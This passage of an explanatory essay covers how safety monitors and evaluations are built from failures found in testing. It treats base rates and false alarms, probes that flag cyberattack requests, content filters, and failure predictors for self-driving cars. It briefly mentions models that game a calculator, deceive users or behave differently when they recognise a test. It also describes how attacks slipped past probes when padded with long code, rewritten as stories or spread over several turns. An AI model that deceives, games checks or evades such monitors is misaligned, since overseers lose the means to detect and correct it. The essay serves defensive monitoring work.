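The known cases are also skewed towards those that attracted publicity, as in incident databases, and developers choose much of what they disclose about their models. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced a voluntary system for publishing cases of misalignment, with six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour from the previous six months. Reports chosen for being unexpected will make failures look harder to predict than they usually are.

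Knowing the outcome also makes earlier warnings look clearer than they were. OpenAI's testers felt that the April update was slightly off, and in retrospect they were right. But OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. If the testers had felt the same unease about all of them, it would have given OpenAI little reason to delay the April one. Checking whether they had would require a record of their doubts about the updates that caused no trouble.

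## Monitors and evaluations built from test-found failures

Developers who expect testing to miss some failures can also watch for them in use. A monitor is a classifier or model that reads a system's inputs, outputs or internal activity and flags likely failures so that a person or another program can step in. Developers have to train it on examples, and before release most of these come from testing, such as attacks written by red-teamers, disengagements from road tests and crashes in a simulator. Developers often use the same examples in evaluations, turning old failures into a fixed set of tests for the next version.

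A monitor trained on failures found in testing can produce false alarms that far outnumber the real ones, because failures are much rarer in use than in its training data. It can also miss failures because they look different in use.

### Rare failures and false alarms

GPT-5.4's calculator hacking appeared in about 35 of every 100,000 replies. Suppose a monitor for an equally common failure catches 95% of cases and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless replies. In 100,000 replies, it would catch about 33 of the 35 failures but also flag about 1,000 harmless replies, so only about 3% of its alarms would be correct. On a test set with 1,000 failures and 1,000 harmless replies, the same monitor would raise 950 correct alarms and 10 false ones, so 99% of its alarms would be correct.

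If π is the share of replies that are failures, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are correct is

πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

For half the alarms to be correct in this example, the monitor could flag no more than about one harmless reply in 3,000.

A developer with a rough estimate of π can predict this problem before release, as long as failures and harmless replies look the same in use as in the test, so that d and f stay the same. The monitor's scores need a similar correction. Suppose the monitor was trained on equal numbers of failures and harmless replies and gives a new reply a 90% chance of being a failure, which is odds of 9 to 1. In use, the starting odds are 35 to 99,965 instead of even, so the corrected odds are 9 × 35/99,965, a probability of about 0.3%.

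Training on equal numbers of failures and non-failures is still reasonable, because a program trained on failures at their natural rate could be right 99.965% of the time by never raising an alarm. In *LaND* (2020), for example, a robot learned to predict its own disengagements from batches in which half the sequences ended in a disengagement.

How many false alarms are tolerable depends on what an alarm does. If it blocks a customer's request, 1,000 wrong alarms for 33 right ones would probably be unacceptable. If it only sends the reply to a slower, more accurate checker, that many may be acceptable. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's monitors for requests to help with cyberattacks. Because real attacks are rare, the researchers counted false alarms ten times as heavily as missed attacks when they set the alarm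 threshold. They also tried passing only the uncertain cases to a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination made fewer weighted errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide.

### Failures that look different

Suppose that the monitor detects 95% of the failures in the test set but only 60% of those that arise naturally. In 100,000 replies it will catch 21 failures and miss 14, although the developer expected it to miss about two. The test score will still be 95%, and the number of alarms will be about 1,021, only slightly below the expected 1,033. The 14 missed failures will be scattered among the 99,000 replies that the monitor passed, and someone who read 1,000 of those would have only a 13% chance of seeing any of the failures.

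Kramár and colleagues measured a much larger drop. Their monitors were probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity as it processes a prompt. The model produces this activity anyway, so running a probe takes far less computation than having a second model read everything. A probe scores each token (a word or part of a word) and combines the scores. The simplest design averages them, while an attention probe learns to weight some tokens more than others.

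Both designs have problems with long prompts. Gemini accepts prompts of up to about a million tokens, and one malicious sentence pasted into a large amount of code barely changes an average over the whole prompt. To test this, the researchers surrounded short attacks and ordinary coding requests with code from public repositories.

| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Ordinary long prompts flagged |
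|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average, trained on short prompts | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe, trained on short prompts | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, trained on long prompts too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Highest-scoring stretch of ten tokens, trained on short prompts | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Highest-scoring tokens only, trained on short prompts | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |

The ordinary attention probe missed one attack in ten on short prompts but almost nine in ten on long prompts, even though the requests were of the same sort. A developer who tested it only on short prompts would not have seen this problem. Adding long prompts to the training data fixed it but made training 22 times as expensive. A probe designed to look for a suspicious stretch anywhere in the prompt did nearly as well at much lower cost. The researchers could design it because they knew how the prompts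 would differ in use.

The last row shows the result of going too far in this direction. A probe that relies on the highest-scoring tokens has more chances to be wrong on a longer prompt. If each token independently had a one-in-a-million chance of a misleadingly high score, a harmless 900,000-token prompt would set off a false alarm about 59% of the time.

Other changes of form were harder to fix. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote the short attacks as stories, the ten-token design missed 42% of them. It also missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns of conversation, although it had been trained on such attacks. The long prompts and the stories were invented for testing, so none of these percentages measures how often the monitor would miss real attacks. Google has put probes based on this work into Gemini, but Kramár and colleagues report that their techniques don't much reduce the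 success of attackers who adapt to the monitor.

Unrepresentative examples can also lead a developer to choose the wrong monitor. The researchers trained 100 copies of each design from different random starting points and kept the one that did best on a validation set, but another copy would often have done much better on the more varied test sets.

### When invented examples worked

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) provide the best counter-evidence in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*. They trained probes to recognise conversations in which a bad answer could do serious harm. GPT-4o wrote all the training examples, yet the probes worked on six outside datasets that included medical transcripts, conversations with tool-using assistants and red-teaming prompts. The average AUROC was above 0.91, which means that a probe shown one high-stakes and one low-stakes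 example would score the high-stakes one higher about 91% of the time.

This is evidence that a monitor can learn from artificial examples, but the test was easier than ordinary use. GPT-4o labelled both the training data and the test data, so the probes may partly have learned what GPT-4o labels as high-stakes, although people who checked a sample mostly agreed with its labels. The researchers also removed ambiguous cases, which a monitor in use would have to judge, and made half of each test set high-stakes.

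AUROC is the same whether failures are common or rare, so it doesn't show what share of alarms would be false in use. With the threshold set to flag 1% of low-stakes conversations, the best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes ones, and the best language model caught 55%. If one conversation in 100 were high-stakes, about 30% of the probe's alarms would be correct, compared with 98% on the balanced test set. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that such probes are better as a first filter than as a monitor whose alarms directly affect users.

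Single words caused some of the mistakes. A probe flagged a message about someone collecting a food delivery through the emergency exit, but stopped flagging it when the researchers removed "emergency". The probe could also fail to flag a request for "responsible money laundering" because of the word "responsible".

Adding just 32 real examples from the same source as the test data improved the probes a great deal, and with more of them the probes outperformed the best language model the researchers had prompted to do the same job. Probes trained on both invented conversations and real examples did better than probes trained on real examples alone, even when there were 256 real examples.

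McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the results indicate how probes might perform where natural examples of a dangerous behaviour are scarce. This inference is harder to accept when the behaviour is the model's own. The stakes of a conversation are mostly visible in its text, whoever wrote it, but to train a monitor for lying, a developer may have to write the lies or order the model to tell them. The model's internal activity while it reads or obeys may differ from its activity when it deceives a user unprompted. McKenzie and colleagues cite mixed evidence on this. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that probes could detect deception reliably across varied datasets, whereas Levinstein and Herrmann found that some earlier probes for truthfulness failed simple tests of generalisation.

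### Content filters and real traffic

Developers of content filters faced the same problem before anyone used probes in a product. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built the filter behind its moderation service. The developers found self-harm in only 0.04% of the user prompts they sampled, so they had GPT-3 write texts on the subject, such as a teenager's forum post about a friend.

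They later trained filters on three collections of examples and tested them on real traffic. The first collection had about 90,000 examples from public sources, the second added 69,000 synthetic examples, and the third added 60,000 labelled examples from OpenAI's own traffic. The scores below are roughly the share of alarms that are correct, averaged over all levels of detection. A perfect filter would score 1.

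| Content | Public data | Public and synthetic | Public, synthetic and real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.621 |
| Hate | 0.417 | 0.551 | 0.843 |
| Extremely graphic violence | 0.165 | 0.093 | 0.443 |
| Sexual content | 0.698 | 0.726 | 0.943 |

Synthetic examples made the filter better at recognising hate but worse at recognising graphic violence, while real traffic improved it in every category. The self-harm scores may depend on very few cases, since a random sample the size of the test set (about 5,500 prompts) would contain only two to five self-harm prompts. But the pattern is the same for sexual content, which is much more common.

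Markov and colleagues attribute much of the gap to the form of the text. Public examples were often short posts from sites such as Twitter, whereas customers' prompts were much longer and often contained worked examples for the model to imitate. OpenAI's red-teamers found that the filter gave high hate scores to text containing a "#", probably because so many of its hateful training examples were tweets. When the researchers used unlabelled customer traffic to train the filter to represent public and customer text in similar ways, its score for detecting self-harm rose from 0.063 to 0.281, with labels from public data alone.

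A monitor built with real traffic from one product may not work well on another. For *ToxicChat*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) collected 10,166 prompts that people had sent to Vicuna, an open-source chatbot, and judged 7.1% of them toxic. OpenAI's moderation service caught only 11.7% of the toxic prompts. This may be partly because Lin and colleagues defined toxicity more broadly than OpenAI, whose categories cover particular kinds of content.

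The threshold also caused part of the failure. Perspective, a tool for moderating online comments, caught only 2.7% of the toxic prompts at its recommended setting. Yet the researchers used the same tool, with a far lower threshold, to decide which prompts were harmless enough to skip when labelling. In a trial, that threshold missed only about one in 48 toxic prompts, though it left about 40% of all prompts for people to read. Perspective's scores therefore still contained useful information about prompts it had not been built for, but a developer who kept the recommended threshold would have lost nearly all of that information.

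Lin and colleagues then trained the same small language model on different collections and tested it on Vicuna's users.

| Training data | Toxic prompts caught | Alarms that were correct | Jailbreaks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six older datasets combined | 37% | 50% | 5% |
| One of the six, on abuse of conversational AI | 47% | 60% | 32% |
| Half of the Vicuna prompts | 69% | 76% | 84% |

The dataset closest to the intended use gave better results alone than as part of a larger mixture, so adding examples from elsewhere can make results worse. The training and test prompts for the last row came from the same website in the same two weeks, so the monitor would probably have done worse on prompts written a year later or on another site.

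### Questions written to fool a model

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of searching for failures, because the collections differ in many other ways. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) isolated this effect in a randomised experiment, reported in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*. They studied question answering rather than monitoring, but they tested whether a model learns better from examples that people made by trying to make a model fail.

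The researchers showed crowdworkers short Wikipedia passages and asked for five questions about each. They randomly assigned each worker to write ordinary questions, to try to fool a model called BERT, or to try to fool another model, ELECTRA. Workers in the last two groups earned 15 cents extra for every question the model got wrong. The researchers then trained models on equal numbers of questions from the same passages.

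Models trained on the adversarial questions usually did better on other adversarial tests. RoBERTa, a third model, answered 21.9% of the questions on one such test exactly right after training on questions that had fooled BERT, compared with 12.8% after training on ordinary ones. On 12 other varied datasets, however, models mostly did better after training on ordinary questions. BERT scored significantly higher on nine of the 12 after ordinary training, by more than ten percentage points on six of them. On a set of biomedical questions, for example, it scored 35.1% after ordinary training and 23.5% after training on the questions that had fooled it.

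This probably happened because the bonus changed what people asked. Workers trying to fool BERT wrote fewer questions about dates and people, which BERT probably answered well, and more that required arithmetic. The losses shrank when the researchers added the adversarial questions to a set of 23,100 ordinary ones instead of using them alone, though on several datasets this still did worse than adding more ordinary questions. A developer who adds red-team examples to plenty of ordinary data therefore risks less than one who has only red-team examples.

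The experiment also shows how a test built from one model's failures can bias a comparison with another model. Before any of this extra training, BERT and RoBERTa did about equally well on the workers' ordinary questions, getting 32.5% and 32.7% exactly right. On the questions that had fooled BERT, RoBERTa scored 7.3% and BERT necessarily scored zero, so that test alone would have made RoBERTa look better. Testing a new model on the old model's failures favours the new model in the same way.

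### Predicting when a car will fail

In driving, recorded disengagements can be used to train failure predictors. Kuhn, Hofbauer and colleagues (2020), in *Introspective Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, used 14 hours of automated driving by BMW test cars. One classifier used camera images, which could show a difficult situation, such as a crowded junction, several seconds ahead. Another used the car's own movements, which could show sudden braking or swerving just before a failure. *Trajectory-Based Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* later used a larger set of over 2,600 disengagements from more than six months of tests.

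In Kuhn (2022), *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Systems*, a predictor that combined images, movements and the car's planned path predicted over 86% of disengagements seven seconds ahead, with a false-alarm rate of just under 15%. If it made one prediction every ten seconds, that rate would produce about 54 false alarms an hour. In a car that disengaged once an hour, fewer than 2% of the alarms would be correct. That might be acceptable for a system that quietly slows the car a little, but not for one that alerts a passenger to take the wheel.

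These predictors learned from real roads, so their training labels are a bigger problem than the situations they cover. Kuhn treats a disengagement as a failure but acknowledges that many would not have ended in a crash. A predictor trained on disengagements learns to predict when test drivers take over, and it can't learn from dangers that neither the driver nor the car detected. The Technical University of Munich (TUM, 2021), where Kuhn did this work, says such a system can predict a problem only if it has encountered similar situations before.

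Another approach uses no failures. Stocco, Calzana and colleagues (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, trained a network to compress and rebuild images from normal driving in a simulator. The network rebuilds familiar scenes well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large error suggests the car is in a situation its training did not prepare it for. They chose an error threshold expected to produce false alarms 5% of the time in normal conditions, then added darkness, rain, snow and fog.

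With one driving model, a version of this monitor warned of 149 of 196 crashes and departures from the road. In normal conditions its false-alarm rate was 4.2%, close to the target. In the new conditions it flagged 13.4% of the stretches where nothing went wrong, and only a third of its alarms came before a failure. The developers did not have to guess how the car would fail, but the threshold they set on clear days produced more false alarms in the rain. This kind of monitor would also have little to react to if the car misjudged an ordinary junction in good weather.

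### Why some examples transfer

In these studies, whether an example came from a test or a user mattered less than whether it shared the features the monitor relied on. GPT-4o's invented conversations worked because the words that mark a conversation as high-stakes are much the same in real ones. Real toxic comments from social media worked badly on chatbot prompts because people insult one another in comments but give a chatbot instructions. Google's attention probe missed attacks that closely resembled the ones it caught but were surrounded by more code.

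*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compares four test set-ups, from software running in a simulator to a real car in real surroundings. When a simulated failure doesn't recur on the road, the paper attributes the mismatch to differences in what the car perceives, how it carries out commands and how it behaves overall. A monitor that checks camera images needs realistic images, but one that detects swerving may work with crude graphics if the simulated car moves accurately.

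The choice of measure accounts for some of the disagreement between studies. On the same data, McKenzie and colleagues' probes look impressive by AUROC but modest at a 1% false-alarm rate. A monitor can also rank cases well but have the wrong threshold, as Perspective did, and a fairly small number of recent examples may be enough to reset the threshold. When the ranking fails, as it did for the average-based probe on long prompts, changing the threshold won't help, and the developer needs different training data or a different design.

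No study cited here shows how well a monitor trained on a model's staged misconduct would detect misconduct in actual use. If the model's internal activity differs when it recognises a test, the monitor could learn to detect tests rather than misconduct.

### Combining test failures with real ones

The most useful precaution is to keep some real failures out of the training data and use them only for testing. Twenty can be enough to expose a large gap in detection rates. A monitor that detects 95% of real failures has about a 92% chance of catching at least 18 out of 20, while one that detects 60% has less than a 1% chance. Finding 20 is difficult because, at 35 failures per 100,000 replies, someone would have to read about 57,000 random replies.

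Using a filter to search real traffic for likely failures reduces the number of prompts people must label. Markov and colleagues scored 500,000 customer prompts with their current filter, then chose about 2,000 for people to label, favouring those with high scores and those whose classification was least certain. Self-harm was 20 times as common in this selection as in a random one. But a developer who tests a monitor only on failures it helped to find will overestimate its performance, because the test will leave out failures the monitor passed with high confidence. Markov and colleagues therefore also selected some prompts at random. If the developer records each prompt's chance of selection, they can apply importance weighting to the whole selection to produce an estimate for ordinary use.

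A new model has not yet failed in real use before its release, but using it to replay recent conversations can produce some close substitutes for those failures. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) describes a similar approach for cars, in which developers adjust a simulator to match physical measurements and then check whether its results hold on the road.

Developers should also report what a search found separately from how often they expect failures in use. For example, a developer could report that red-teamers found 12 ways to get help with a cyberattack in 200 hours, which shows the model's weaknesses and the effort needed to exploit them. It could then give a separate estimate for ordinary use, such as three harmful replies per 100,000 recent conversations. A single pass rate that combines prompts from red-teaming and ordinary use is hard to interpret because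 it depends on how many of each the developer happened to include.

Both the threshold and the expected rate need regular checks against recent use. If engineers repair most of a fault and its failures fall from 35 to 3.5 per 100,000 replies, the share of alarms that are correct in the earlier example falls from about 3% to 0.3%, although nothing is wrong with the monitor. The remaining failures may also be less like the monitor's examples, so a detection rate measured before the repair can be out of date.

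Some severe harms may never have occurred, so developers have no real failures to train or test a monitor on and must keep searching for ways to cause them. They can still avoid testing the monitor on near copies of its training examples. Kramár and colleagues trained without any long prompts or jailbreaks, then tested on both, and found that a probe that scored well on short attacks missed most of the long ones. A developer could also hold back every attack by one red team, or every attack in one language, to see how well the monitor detects a style that was not in its training data. This would not measure how often the monitor would catch future attackers, who may choose a style that no tester has thought of.
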